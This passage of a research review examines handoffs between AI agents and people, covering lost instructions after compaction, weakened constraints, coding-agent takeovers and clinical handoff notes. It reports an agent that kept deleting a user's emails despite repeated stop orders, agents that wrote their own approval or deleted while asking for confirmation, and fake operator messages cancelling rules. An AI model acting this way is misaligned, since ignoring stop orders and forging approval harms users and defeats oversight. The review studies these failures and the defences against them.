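Longer records make the problem worse. In records of agents using tools, Wang and colleagues found that up to about 90 percent of instructions survived when the record was 10,000 tokens long. At 100,000 tokens, the best of the open-weight systems they tested kept 36 percent. Its summaries had grown only from 533 to 631 tokens on average, so ten times as much material had to fit into almost the same space. The same system also kept a smaller share of instructions from the start of the record (36 percent) than from the middle (57 percent)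 or the end (80 percent). This matters because people often state their limits at the start.

### Taking back control

When Yue saw the deletions, she tried to take the task back, but this second handoff, from the agent to her, failed as well. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and stopped it there.

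Yue needed the agent to stop and to tell her what it had already deleted, but it did neither in response to her messages. The driver of an automated car can take over by steering, whether or not the software has identified the reason. From her phone, Yue could only send chat messages, so the agent had to process her order to stop like any other message.

OpenClaw already had some stop phrases, which its software recognizes without relying on the language model's judgment. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and allowed for exclamation marks (OpenClaw, 2026). A beta with the same change was available by February 25, about two days after Yue's post. OpenClaw's help page now lists all three of the orders she typed. The entry in the release notes doesn't mention her, but the matching words make a connection likely.

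A stop phrase works only if it is the whole message. "Stop, those are work emails" is not on the list, so it would probably reach the model as ordinary text. Models don't handle such corrections reliably. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on website tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through, and found that even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions. The new phrases make it easier to stop the agent, but the user still has to find out what it has already deleted.

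### Mentioning a condition and keeping its force

By Yue's account, her instruction disappeared. A constraint can also stay in the handoff message but no longer stop anyone. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun and colleagues studied this with invented office tasks. In one, an agent has to send a vendor a summary before a deadline, but the security review has not approved the summary for sharing.

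Each trial had three stages. A reviewer with the full record identified the condition that blocked the action. A model then wrote a handoff message. Finally, an executor chose an action from a list, using the message, the goal and some visible notes, but without access to the full policy record. The researchers describe such a constraint in four parts, which also fit Yue's instruction:

| Part of the constraint | The vendor summary | Yue's inbox |
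|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Do not send it | Do not archive or delete anything |
| Unmet prerequisite | Approval from the security review | Yue's approval |
| Responsible authority | The security reviewers | Yue |
| Permitted fallback | Request approval | Suggest what to delete |

In the vendor example, the handoff message called the approval "a formality that will be completed after" and said it should not delay the deadline. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway. A check for the word "approval" would have passed the handoff message, even though the message no longer made approval a requirement.

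The reviewer had correctly identified the constraint in all 1,296 trials of the main experiment. The researchers varied how the model wrote the message. They counted a constraint as weakened if the message dropped a necessary part of it or presented it as optional.

| How the model wrote the message | Constraint weakened | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Carried the constraint forward directly | 0% | 0% |
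| Left the approval for someone later to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed the message repeatedly | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compressed it but preserved its structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted the constraint into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |

Repeated compression weakened more constraints than deferred ownership (leaving the approval to someone later), but led to about half as many forbidden actions. One possible reason is that a compressed message may only leave out the reason to stop, while a message that defers the approval can also seem to permit the action. The comparison is inexact because the two conditions came from different sets of trials. Also, the repeated compression trials used a single model response to simulate all the stages, rather than separate agents passing the message along.

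### Repairing the message or checking before acting

Sun and colleagues then added parts of the constraint back to damaged messages. Each row of this table covers 64 trials based on the same tasks, with newly written messages.

| Added to the message | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2% |
| The unmet prerequisite | 73.4% |
| The responsible authority | 21.9% |
| The permitted fallback | 10.9% |
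| The stop label | 0% |
| All four parts | 0% |

Adding only a note that approval was missing hardly helped, whereas labeling the action as blocked prevented every forbidden action. This is partly due to the experiment's design, because the executors were instructed to obey an explicit block and to treat a caveat as non-blocking. By the researchers' measure, 73.4 percent of the constraints were still weakened even with the label. An executor told only not to send the summary may have no information on whom to ask or when the ban ends.

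In another test, the researchers ran the same 64 damaged messages through two executor set-ups. Restoring all four parts raised the share of runs in which the executor recognized the block from 6.2 to 99.2 percent, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2 percent to zero. When the researchers left the messages unrepaired but told the executors to check for visible authorization before acting, forbidden actions fell to 1.6 percent. Stricter checks eliminated them.

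The check probably worked because it made the executor require a sign of approval before going ahead, instead of going ahead unless the message clearly told it to stop. A message that called the approval a formality did not provide that sign.

The executors now avoided the forbidden action in 126 of 128 runs, but 61 of the 64 messages still had a weakened constraint. If the first executor requests approval and passes the same message to a second agent that has no such check, the second agent may send the summary before the approval arrives.

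These rates don't show how often constraints weaken in real work. The tasks were synthetic, the permissions never changed, and the executors chose from short lists of actions that nobody carried out. The researchers also designed the writing conditions to make the constraint harder to preserve. The rates varied widely by model. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro in its thinking mode did so in 58.3 percent of trials.

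Whether a constraint counted as weakened depended partly on labels from the model that had written the message. Five other models judged 240 messages without seeing those labels. Their majority agreed with the original measure 93 percent of the time on whether the constraint still had force, but only 65 percent of the time on whether the message identified the responsible authority. The main contrast is therefore more reliable than the results about identifying the authority.

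### Rules in the message and permissions outside it

One way to protect a constraint is to store it where compaction can't remove it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code reloads a project's main instruction file after compaction, but rules for particular folders or files are lost in the summary and return only when the agent next opens a matching file. *openclaw memory masterclass*, by velvetshark, advises OpenClaw users to put lasting rules in files, because rules typed in the chat don't survive. OpenClaw can also give the agent an extra turn to save notes before compaction. But the agent decides what to save, as codepointer explains in *8 Ways to Stop Agents from Losing Context*, so the notes won't help if it overlooks an instruction.

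Wang and colleagues automated this protection. A small model read each user message and copied any lasting instruction into a separate list, which the software added to every summary. This method kept 90 to 95 percent of the instructions. With the list, a model asked to choose between an action that followed an instruction and one that broke it chose correctly in 93 to 96 percent of cases, compared with about 54 percent with the ordinary summary, little better than chance. Chen put the exact rule back after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens. This prevented all violations in the main test, and in a separate test, agents still completed 99 percent of permitted actions.

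But an agent may not obey a rule even when it can see it. When Wang and colleagues' scripted user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 continuations. In one case the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and acted on it. In another it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool in the same step. Chen found that a fake operator message cancelling the rule led to violations in 17 percent of cases. Labelling the rule as the operator's reduced this only to 10 percent, because the model couldn't reliably tell a real operator's message from an imitation. Chen concludes that the operator's authority has to come through a channel outside the text.

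Permissions can provide such a channel. In OpenClaw's documentation, *Exec approvals* describes a check the software makes before a command runs on the user's computer. In "ask" mode, commands on an approved list run freely and others wait for a person's approval. If the software can't reach anyone, it blocks the command by default. If Yue's agent had run in this mode with no deletion command on the list, it would have needed approval to delete her emails, even after losing her instruction.

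The list has to be precise. The agent searched Yue's mail with a program called gog. If she had approved the whole program to allow searches, the agent could also have run any deletion command gog offers. OpenClaw lets users approve only particular forms of a command, which could allow searches while deletions wait for approval. But according to its documentation, commands on the user's own machine run with full access and no routine prompts by default, so a user who wants this protection has to turn it on. Approving hundreds of deletions one by one would also invite approval fatigue, so it would be easier to check a complete list of deletions carefully and approve it once.

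Permissions can't replace the message entirely. They can block a deletion, but the agent still needs the message to know that it should keep making suggestions in the meantime. Some of the instructions in Wang and colleagues' tests, such as using metric units or citing primary sources, would also be hard to turn into permissions. And an agent that knows only that a command failed may look for a way around the block, as Grigorev had read.

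*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) proposes a design that combines the two. A handoff message refers to facts in a separate register and can't change them. Each receiver checks the current record and has to obtain its own authority for the task, even if an earlier agent had permission. In the vendor example, a message could still include the claim that the security review is a formality, but the register would contain no approval and the executor would have no authority to send the summary.

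## Coding agents resuming interrupted work

Sun and colleagues used office tasks to test whether a receiver would break a rule. Studies of programming agents instead test how well and how efficiently a receiver can finish a job when only the handoff message changes. Programming suits these experiments because researchers can freeze the files at any moment, start several receivers from the same point, and run the project's tests at the end.

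### Whole record or short account

Companies that build agents have given opposite advice about what to pass on. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), from Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, argued for passing on everything. In Yan's example, an agent splits the job of copying the game Flappy Bird between two others. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., the other builds a bird that moves wrongly, and a final agent has to combine them. Giving both agents the original request might not prevent the mismatch, because each makes unwritten choices about style and unusual cases. Yan therefore wanted agents to see each other's full record of work. He conceded that when a very long job outgrows the context window, a model has to compress the history into its key events and decisions, which he called hard to get right.

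For jobs that last days, Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) recommends that the agent keep a short progress file with the current status, completed tasks, failed approaches, accuracy at key points and known limitations. Anthropic considers the failed approaches the most important part, because later sessions would otherwise try them again. A sample entry records a numerical method that failed, the reason it failed, and the method that replaced it. AI Engineer (2026) describes a similar arrangement from Anthropic, in which the first agent turns a broad request into a list of features, each marked as passing or failing its tests.

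Neither company published a controlled comparison alongside this advice. Yan's example also involves agents working in parallel, while in the experiments below one agent takes over from another.

### What the files alone don't show

KC and Budathoki used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source software with tests that show whether a repair works. A Qwen model began each repair. The researchers interrupted it after its first edit to the program, after its first test result, and, if a test had failed, after its next edit. This produced 181 interruption points. From each one, another copy of Qwen and two other models, Gemma and Devstral, continued with one of four messages:

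- the files and the original task only;
- the full record of the sender's commands, results and edits;
- a summary in ordinary prose;
- structured notes.

Software used the logs to fill in some fields of the structured notes, such as the changed files and the latest test result. The sender's model filled in the others, such as what was still uncertain, what might need undoing and what to do next. All receivers had instructions to check the message against the files before relying on it.

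| Receiver | Measure | Files only | Full record | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Median steps | 99 | 41 | 53 | 55 |
| Qwen | Solved | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemma | Median steps | 49 | 21 | 33 | 39 |
| Gemma | Solved | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Devstral | Median steps | 175 | 73 | 123 | 125 |
| Devstral | Solved | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

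A step is one action by the agent or one response from a tool. The number of steps a message saves measures how much rediscovery it spares the agent. The full record saved 57 to 59 percent of steps, and the two kinds of notes saved 20 to 46 percent. Each combination ran only once, but the savings were similar when the researchers repeated 40 of the Qwen handoffs three times.

The full record made the receiver's first prompt much longer, at a median of 87,000 characters compared with about 10,000 for either kind of notes. It still reduced the total text the models processed, because a model processes its context again at every step, and the models took fewer steps with the full record. Qwen processed a median of 1.63 million tokens per job with files only, 811,000 with the full record, and 602,000 with the summary, even though the full record saved it the most steps. The token counts exclude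 writing the notes.

The share of problems solved rose less consistently. The full record raised it by a statistically significant amount for all three receivers, while notes did so only for Devstral. One reason is that a receiver with only the files can often recover what it needs by reading the changed code and rerunning the tests, so the missing message adds steps but doesn't cause a failure.

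Many outcomes hardly depended on the message. At 61 of the 181 points, the sender's repair already passed the tests, and the receiver only had to avoid breaking it. At another 110, the problem was still unsolved, and no receiver solved more than 28 percent of these with any message. Most of them were probably too hard for these models. When Qwen took over once with only the files and once with the full record, the two attempts had the same outcome at 158 of the 181 points. The message could affect success at only the other 23, but it could save steps at any of the 181.

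### After a failed attempt

Receivers that got only the files took the most steps when the sender was interrupted after a test had failed and it had made its next edit. Qwen's median was 122 steps in this case, compared with 101 after a first edit, and Devstral's was 191, compared with 169. The files contain the sender's latest edit but not the test it ran, the resulting error, or the reason for the edit, so the receiver can't tell whether the edit is a considered repair or a guess.

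The full record also helped two of the receivers most at these points, raising success from 35.5 to 48.4 percent for Qwen and from 19.4 to 38.7 percent for Devstral. Gemma gained no more from it here than at other points, and did worse with a summary than with the files alone. There were only 31 such interruptions, so Devstral's large gain amounts to six more problems solved. Still, the result supports Anthropic's advice to write down failed approaches, since a receiver can't easily recover them from the files.

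KC and Budathoki also examined individual cases to see why a message helped or failed. In one, only the structured notes led to a solution. They identified the fault, the relevant test and the sender's doubts about its partial repair. In another, the full record and the summary led to a solution but the structured notes didn't, because they left it unclear whether the tests had passed. Some receivers trusted a mistaken interpretation in the message and continued with an unproductive approach. Others spent effort separating useful evidence in the full record from earlier approaches that had failed.

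### The history and the current state

The interrupted repairs do not show whether a short account is better than an equally long piece of the record. Li, Maeda and colleagues tested this with 1,039 tasks and six receivers. In 300 of the tasks, the receiver takes over an attempt to repair a software fault after ten actions and must identify the relevant lines of code. The other 739 are the invented tasks described earlier, in which the receiver continues a conversation, an order-service job or a report on unfinished programming. GPT-4.1 wrote the structured accounts, with a target length of 1,600 to 1,800 characters each.

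All six receivers were better at finding code with the structured account than with the most recent part of the transcript. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the relevant lines and penalizes naming irrelevant ones, they scored 0.19 to 0.26 with the structured account and 0.03 to 0.15 with the recent transcript. The gain was largest when the sender had come across a relevant file early and then moved to something else. The structured accounts named an average of 93 percent of the relevant files that the sender had already come across, compared with 12.6 percent for the recent transcripts.

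On the 739 continuation tasks, the researchers counted how often a receiver met every requirement.

| Receiver | Recent transcript | Structured account | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 52.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.1% | 50.2% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35.0% | 47.2% | 55.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36.7% | 47.2% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 30.7% | 42.9% | 53.9% |
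| Kimi K2 | 27.5% | 36.5% | 42.2% |

Every receiver did best with the full history, which favors Yan's side of the dispute as long as the history fits in the context window. With a prose summary of the same length as the structured account, GPT-5.4 passed only 42.8 percent of the tasks, partly because the length limit cut off 284 of the 739 summaries. But among the conversation and order tasks with complete summaries, the structured account still led by about three points in the average share of requirements met.

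The structured account's advantage over the recent transcript is less certain. When the receiver also had to report an order's status correctly in one more field, the structured account did worse than the recent transcript for five of the six receivers, though chance could explain four of those five reversals. With the sixth receiver, GPT-5.4, the structured account kept an advantage of about six points.

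GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 percent when told the state it was supposed to reach, 27 points higher than with the full history, and one of the tasks shows why. A user settles eight points about a project, then changes the color from teal to orange, a total from 9 to 14, and the region from Asia-Pacific to Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The full history contains all these facts, but the receiver has to work out which ones still hold, while the target state lists "orange" and "14" directly. Since the full history left nothing out, the gap comes mostly from having to work out the current state.

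Even with the target state, GPT-5.4 failed about 15 percent of the tasks. The pass mark is strict, since a conversation task has 17 separate requirements and the receiver must meet them all. A receiver with an independent 98 percent chance of meeting each one would pass only 71 percent of such tasks.

Receivers can also repeat an action that the handoff message records as complete. Both of the repeated address changes described earlier occurred in one such task, where only a final report remained. Claude checked the order and submitted the report. Qwen and DeepSeek changed the address again, and Qwen then stopped without submitting a report, although it had submitted one when given the recent transcript. Across all the order tasks, the structured account raised the share of receivers that correctly reported completed actions from 77 to 87 percent, but the share of runs with at most one address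 change stayed at about 95 percent. Repeating an address change is harmless because the address stays the same, but repeating a refund would pay out the money twice.

### When the stronger model gives or receives

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) examined whether the best message depends on which model is stronger. They used all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and two pairs of models, each with a cheaper, weaker model and a more expensive, stronger one. The receiver always got the edited files, along with either the full record, a summary or neither. The table gives the share of problems solved, averaged over seven handoff times. The last column shows the share solved when the receiver worked alone from the beginning on the same problems.

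| Sender and receiver | Full record | Sender's summary | No record | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 (stronger) | 69.2% | 71.8% | 72.4% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol (stronger) | 67.5% | 68.8% | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 (weaker) | 65.6% | 66.8% | 60.9% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna (weaker) | 81.0% | 79.8% | 75.4% | 63.6% |

The weaker models did better when given the stronger model's record, but the stronger models did worse when given the weaker model's record. All four differences between the full record and no record are statistically significant.

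Opus solved fewer problems when it continued the work of Haiku, a weaker model, than when it worked alone, whatever handoff message it received. Continuing with the full record cost an average of $1.61 per problem. Discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus would have cost $0.90, including the discarded work, and solved more problems. The full record was expensive because each of Opus's steps cost 2.2 times as much with it as with a summary. When Haiku continued Opus's work, it needed 1.6 times as many steps without Opus's record as with a summary of it, because it had to rediscover what Opus had already found.

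The stronger model may do worse because it treats the weaker one's reasoning as its own, since the full record looks like its own earlier conversation. The researchers tested this by adding a note that a different model had done the earlier work. Opus's success rate rose only from 69.3 to 70.5 percent, so this confusion can explain only a small part of the loss.

In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues tested several pairs of models, giving the receiver a record either in its context or in a log file. When Qwen3.8-27B handed over to one of three stronger models, the receiver solved more tasks with the log file in 10 of 12 comparisons and the same number in another. When GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 handed over to Qwen, Qwen solved more tasks with the record in context in seven of eight comparisons and the same number in the last.

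GPT-5.6 Sol was an exception. When it handed over to Qwen, the log file was better in three of four comparisons. The researchers suggest that this may be because Sol, unlike GLM and Kimi, doesn't reveal its full reasoning, so the record in context contained what Sol had done but little of why. If they are right, the reasons are what make the record useful, which supports Yan's argument about unstated decisions.

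A further set of runs suggests that the advantage of having the record in context depends on the receiver's ability. GPT-5.6 Luna is a much stronger receiver than Qwen. On DeepSWE, one of the study's two benchmarks, Luna alone solves 60.2 percent of the 113 long programming tasks and Qwen 29.2 percent. Across both benchmarks and the same four senders, having the record in context was better for Qwen in seven of eight comparisons and equal in one. For Luna, it was better in four, worse in three and equal in one. Some of these differences were only one or two tasks.

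The full record helped all of KC and Budathoki's receivers, which seems to contradict the finding that a record can do harm. The results may differ because these receivers were not clearly stronger than the sender. With the files alone, the copy of Qwen solved more problems than Gemma or Devstral. Devstral solved the fewest and gained the most from the record.

### When to hand over

How much a message can achieve also depends on the state of the work. Kimi alone solved 73.5 percent of the DeepSWE tasks. When it handed over to Qwen after 45 percent of its usual number of steps, the pair solved 72.6 percent and cost 61.5 percent less. This cost excludes Qwen, because people can run it on their own computers.

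Li, Jiang and colleagues looked at tasks where Qwen failed after an early handoff but succeeded after a later one. In the successful cases, the stronger model had usually produced a substantial draft, tested or inspected it, and narrowed down the remaining work. The draft didn't have to work. In one task, GLM was writing a program to compress a file, and Qwen failed when it took over at 30 percent. At 45 percent the program was still wrong, but GLM had traced the fault to a small part of the encoding, and Qwen rewrote it successfully. A failed test can therefore be among the most useful information in a handoff, provided the sender has worked out what it means.

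The stronger models were bad at deciding when to hand over work. The researchers described the signs that a task was ready and told the models to hand it over when they recognized those signs. Across 113 tasks, Kimi never handed over, GLM did so six times, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so every time. The researchers instead trained a small model to monitor the work and decide when to hand it over. This reduced costs by an average of 65.9 percent across 11 pairs of models, again counting Qwen as free, but some pairs solved noticeably fewer tasks than the stronger model alone.

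### How the dispute stands

The evidence supports passing the whole record when a weaker model takes over from a stronger one, or when the history is short enough for the receiver to use all of it. It supports passing a short account or none when a stronger model takes over from a weaker one. A short account is also better when the full record doesn't fit, as long as it includes earlier facts that a transcript of only the recent work would miss.

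Whether the account needs fixed fields is less clear. KC and Budathoki found that structured notes and a prose summary led to success rates within about one point of each other for every receiver. Li, Maeda and colleagues found a larger advantage for structure, but their two formats also contained different facts.

Both companies have since moved away from a single rule. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition's reviewing agent works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code. It finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin submits. Yan thinks this works partly because a reviewer without the history has to reason from the code itself and may question a choice the coding agent took for granted. But when a weaker model sends a question to a stronger one, Cognition passes on the full context, because a selection might leave out something the stronger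 model needs. This doesn't conflict with Ganz and colleagues' results, since the stronger model only answers the question and the weaker model continues the work. Yan still lists passing on context without "drowning the receiver" as an open problem.

Such advice can go out of date quickly, as Anthropic found. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish jobs too early as its context window filled up, so Anthropic cleared the context and started a fresh agent from a structured handoff. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this tendency, and according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the resets had become "dead weight". That post describes a system that stores the full log outside the context window and lets the agent retrieve parts of it, because it is hard to know in advance which details a later step will need. The log file in *AgentBaton* works similarly. It loses nothing, but the receiver has to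 realize there is something to look up, and Qwen usually did better when it was given the record directly.

### How far this applies to people

None of these experiments had a human receiver. Some of the results probably apply to people too, because they depend on what the message contains. A programmer who opens a half-finished repair can't see from the files which test failed or why the last change was made. She would also have to work out the current state from a long history, and might get it wrong.

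The best length for a handoff message probably differs between people and language models. A record of 87,000 characters is roughly 14,500 words, which would take a person about an hour to read at 240 words a minute. The structured notes added only about 2,800 characters to the original task, or two minutes of reading. A model takes in either one in a single step, so a full record can save a model many steps but take a person more time to read than it saves. Steps also don't convert easily into human effort, because rerunning a test is one more command for an agent, but a person may have to set up the software first.

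It is harder to say whether the effect of relative strength carries over. HSE warns about handovers from experienced to inexperienced staff, which suggests that a less experienced person also needs more from the sender. But an expert who takes over from a beginner can skim the notes, ignore the bad ideas and call the beginner with a question, which the receiving models in these experiments couldn't do.

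## Reports written for a person who takes over from a machine

A programmer who takes over a half-finished repair from an agent is unlikely to spend an hour reading its full log, so she will probably rely on a shorter report that a language model has written from it. The report should tell her the current state of the work, which statements to check, and anything useful that the log couldn't record. Most of the available evidence is about what such reports contain rather than what readers do with them.

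### A player's note and a game's log

Bishop and colleagues built a system that writes a handover report from the outgoing worker's note and a computer log. They tested it with a game loosely based on a hospital floor. Each of 13 university students had ten minutes to help five patients in different rooms. For each patient, the player had to fetch an item from a storeroom, then find a particular colleague and bring back some information. A two-minute memory game interrupted them halfway through. Nobody could finish in time, so every player had one task per patient left to hand over. They then had five minutes to write a note for someone who knew nothing about the game.

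The log recorded which rooms the player entered, whom they approached, and what they picked up or delivered. It did not record what anyone said, so often only the player knew what a patient had asked for. The researchers designed the log this way so that it and the player would each provide information the other lacked.

Suppose a player writes that "someone in Room 1 needs the gold medicine". The system processes this in five steps:

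1. It extracts facts from both sources. A language model rewrites the player's sentence in a standard form, and fixed rules convert the log entries into the same form. One entry becomes "Lily is in Room 1".
2. It aligns the two sets of facts and works out that "someone in Room 1" is Lily.
3. It compares them. Lily's need for the medicine appears only in the note, so the system records the player as its only source. If the note had placed Lily in Room 3, the system would have kept both locations and flagged a conflict.
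4. It drops facts that later events have replaced. If the log shows a later delivery of the gold medicine to Lily, the system removes her need for it.
5. A language model writes the report from the remaining facts, which the system has grouped by room.

Because of the fourth step, the reader doesn't have to work out from a full history which facts still hold, a task GPT-5.4 often got wrong in the takeover benchmark. But the finished report doesn't show where each fact came from or which facts conflict, although the system records both. The next player can't tell a logged delivery from something the previous player remembered, much as the colleague in the refund case couldn't tell a customer's statement from a ledger entry.

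### Search effort saved and false leads

The researchers estimated how much searching each report would save the next player, who has to find out where the patients are, what they need and where to get it. They also estimated how much false statements would set the player back, since these could send the player to the wrong room. The combined score is the searching still to be done plus three times the setback from false statements, so lower is better. The table gives medians for five kinds of report.

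| Source of the report | Combined cost | Share due to false statements |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own note, unchanged | 1,151 | 35% |
| The log alone, processed by the system | 275 | 0% |
| Note and log, processed by the system, unfinished needs only | 370 | 37% |
| Note and log, processed by the system, all known facts | 361 | 55% |
| Note and log, given to a language model in a single prompt | 773 | 68% |

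The system's report on unfinished needs saved a median of 549 units of searching, compared with 159 for the players' notes. It also saved significantly more than the report from the log alone. But it contained more false statements than the log-only report, mostly because players had misremembered names, places or details that the system couldn't correct from the log. False statements added a median of 46 units of searching for this report, 136 for the players' notes and 180 for the single-prompt report, which repeated the players' mistakes and introduced new ones.

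The log-only report has the lowest combined penalty even though it saves less searching than the report from both sources. This ranking depends on counting a false statement three times as heavily as a missing one, a weight the researchers chose. They based their conclusions on the two separate measures, not the combined penalty. The player's note is probably worth including when a mistake would do little harm. If a mistake could lead to a wrong dose, the reader may be better off with a gap she knows she has to fill.

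The report on unfinished needs saved about as much searching as the one with all known facts, and about 70 percent more relative to its length. This suggests that the shorter report is better for a busy reader, although nobody timed any readers.

The system's advantage over a single prompt also depended on the model. The results above come from GPT-4.1-mini. With the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, the combined cost fell to 203 when a single prompt included both sources, compared with 233 for the five-step system. That single prompt saved more searching than any other condition, without adding false statements. The five steps therefore seem to help a weak model more than a strong one. They still produce a record of sources and conflicts that people can inspect. If the report displayed that record, it would help a reader decide what to check.

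These figures come from only 13 unfinished games, and nobody used the reports to resume a game. The researchers calculated how much searching a reader could avoid, but a real reader might overlook a line or distrust a correct one. The log was also always accurate, while real records can contain errors.

### What only the players knew

On average, 56 percent of the clauses in the players' notes described the current state and 35 percent gave advice or general knowledge from playing the game, although the second share ranged from zero to 66 percent. One player advised dealing with one patient at a time. Another explained that most patients wanted a message delivered and the reply brought back.

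The system has no category for such advice, so the report leaves most of it out, and it earns no points in the scoring. The players' low scores therefore understate how much their notes might help a newcomer. Bishop and colleagues suggest that the system should establish the current state and the sender should supply intentions, strategy and warnings. The report would keep the sender's contributions word for word and mark them as unverified. Professionals might need less of this advice than the students, who had never played the game.

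### Notes drafted for doctors and nurses

Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, trained Llama 2 to draft notes for patients moving from an emergency department to a ward. Three emergency physicians rated the model's notes and the original physicians' notes for 50 real patients.

The paper gives a "rate of incorrectness" of 9.6 percent for the model and 2.0 percent for physicians. These percentages exactly match how far the average correctness scores, 4.52 and 4.90, fell short of the maximum of 5, so they don't seem to be the share of notes with errors. The raters gave the model's notes less than full marks for correctness in 35 percent of ratings, compared with 9 percent for the physicians' notes. In 8.7 percent of ratings, they thought that missing information in the model's note could put the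 patient at significant risk if nobody corrected it. They never gave a physician's note that rating. They judged none of the model's errors to be life-threatening.

Automatic scoring instead rated the model's notes higher. Hartman and colleagues explain that these scores reward detail and similarity to the source records, while physicians write concisely and often add things they know that aren't in the records. Llama 2 is now a very old model, so its error rate is weak evidence about current models. But any score based only on the records will undervalue what the sender alone knows, as the game's scoring did.

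*Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* (Genes, Simon and colleagues, 2025) reports on summaries that GPT-4 wrote for 50 emergency patients, using the I-PASS handoff format. Emergency staff raised safety concerns about 6 percent of them. In six comments, staff noted missing medications, test results or other essential details, and in eight they disagreed with how the model had described matters such as the patient's stability. These raters worked in the department sending the patient, so they could notice that a drug they knew about was missing. A ward doctor reading the same summary might not. The researchers recommend that future studies include the recipients.

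The largest deployment was in three hospitals in Taiwan, where Gemini 1.5 Pro began drafting nurses' handover notes in October 2024 (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*). The average time per note fell from 3.5 to 4.3 minutes, depending on the hospital and shift, to 1.2 to 2.5 minutes, including the nurse's review. The researchers had only one month of data from before the change.

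Nurses edited between 51 and 86 percent of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month, so they often did more than click "Confirm". But any change counts as an edit, whether it fixes a comma or adds an allergy the draft left out. Chen and colleagues leave comparing the drafts with the final notes to future work, so the editing rate can't be used as an error rate.

Some omissions could also come from the system's design. It instructs the model to include laboratory results from the last 48 hours and X-ray and scan reports from the last 24. A three-day-old scan that explains the current treatment may appear only if another part of the record mentions it or the nurse adds it. The model also drafts the nursing recommendations. Nurses used to write these themselves in a blank field, which was a natural place for advice that no record contained. The new form still has a blank field,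 labelled "Others".

### Why omissions get through

In newer evaluations, omissions are more common than invented facts. In a pilot at a Stanford hospital unit, a model wrote daily summaries of patients' stays for use in discharge summaries, which inform the doctors who take over their care outside the hospital. TechTarget reports that physicians who gave safety feedback on 100 of the daily summaries noted omissions in 25 percent, inaccuracies in 20 percent and invented content in 2 percent. They rated about 88 percent as having no potential for harm.

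*OmitEHR* (2026) searches a patient's records for important facts that a summary lacks. Two clinicians independently reviewed its ten strongest candidate omissions for each of 25 model-written summaries. Both confirmed at least one meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 summaries, and they agreed on an average of 2.8 per summary.

This is far more than the Stanford physicians noted, although the two studies covered different patients and summaries. One likely reason is that the Stanford physicians had to notice omissions themselves, while *OmitEHR* showed the clinicians what to consider. The clinicians also often disagreed about what mattered, so a summary that is complete enough for one doctor may not be for another. At least one clinician considered 141 of the 250 candidates meaningful, but both considered only 71 meaningful.

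Physicians leave things out too, so comparing the model's summaries with theirs is more informative. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs without knowing whether a physician or a model had written each summary. The model's summaries were less complete but more concise, and correctness did not differ significantly. Each pair had two reviewers, and both trusted 85.3 percent of the model's summaries and 95.5 percent of the physicians'. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, which covered 100 hospital stays, reviewers liked the two kinds equally. The model's summaries were more likely to contain errors, but the reviewers considered the potential for harm low.

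A small error can be as hard to notice as an omission. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports a summary that called the narrowing of a patient's heart valve "severe" when the record called it "moderate". Either word makes sense there, so the reader would have to open the record to find the mistake.

Checking everything this way would take some of the time a draft saves. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a randomized pilot at Kyoto University Hospital, physicians who edited drafts finished discharge summaries 59 seconds faster than those who wrote from scratch. The pilot had only 17 physicians, so this difference could be due to chance, and those who edited drafts took longer over referral letters. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that physicians there felt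 significantly less burned out but saved less time than they thought.

TrialX's *Structured Handoff Using Intelligent Framework for Transitions (SHIFT) Trial* describes a randomized trial in which some hospital doctors receive AI drafts of their handoffs. The trial will measure how long doctors spend writing handoffs and how exhausted they are, but these measures won't show whether the next doctor is better informed.

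### Whether the person is ready to take over

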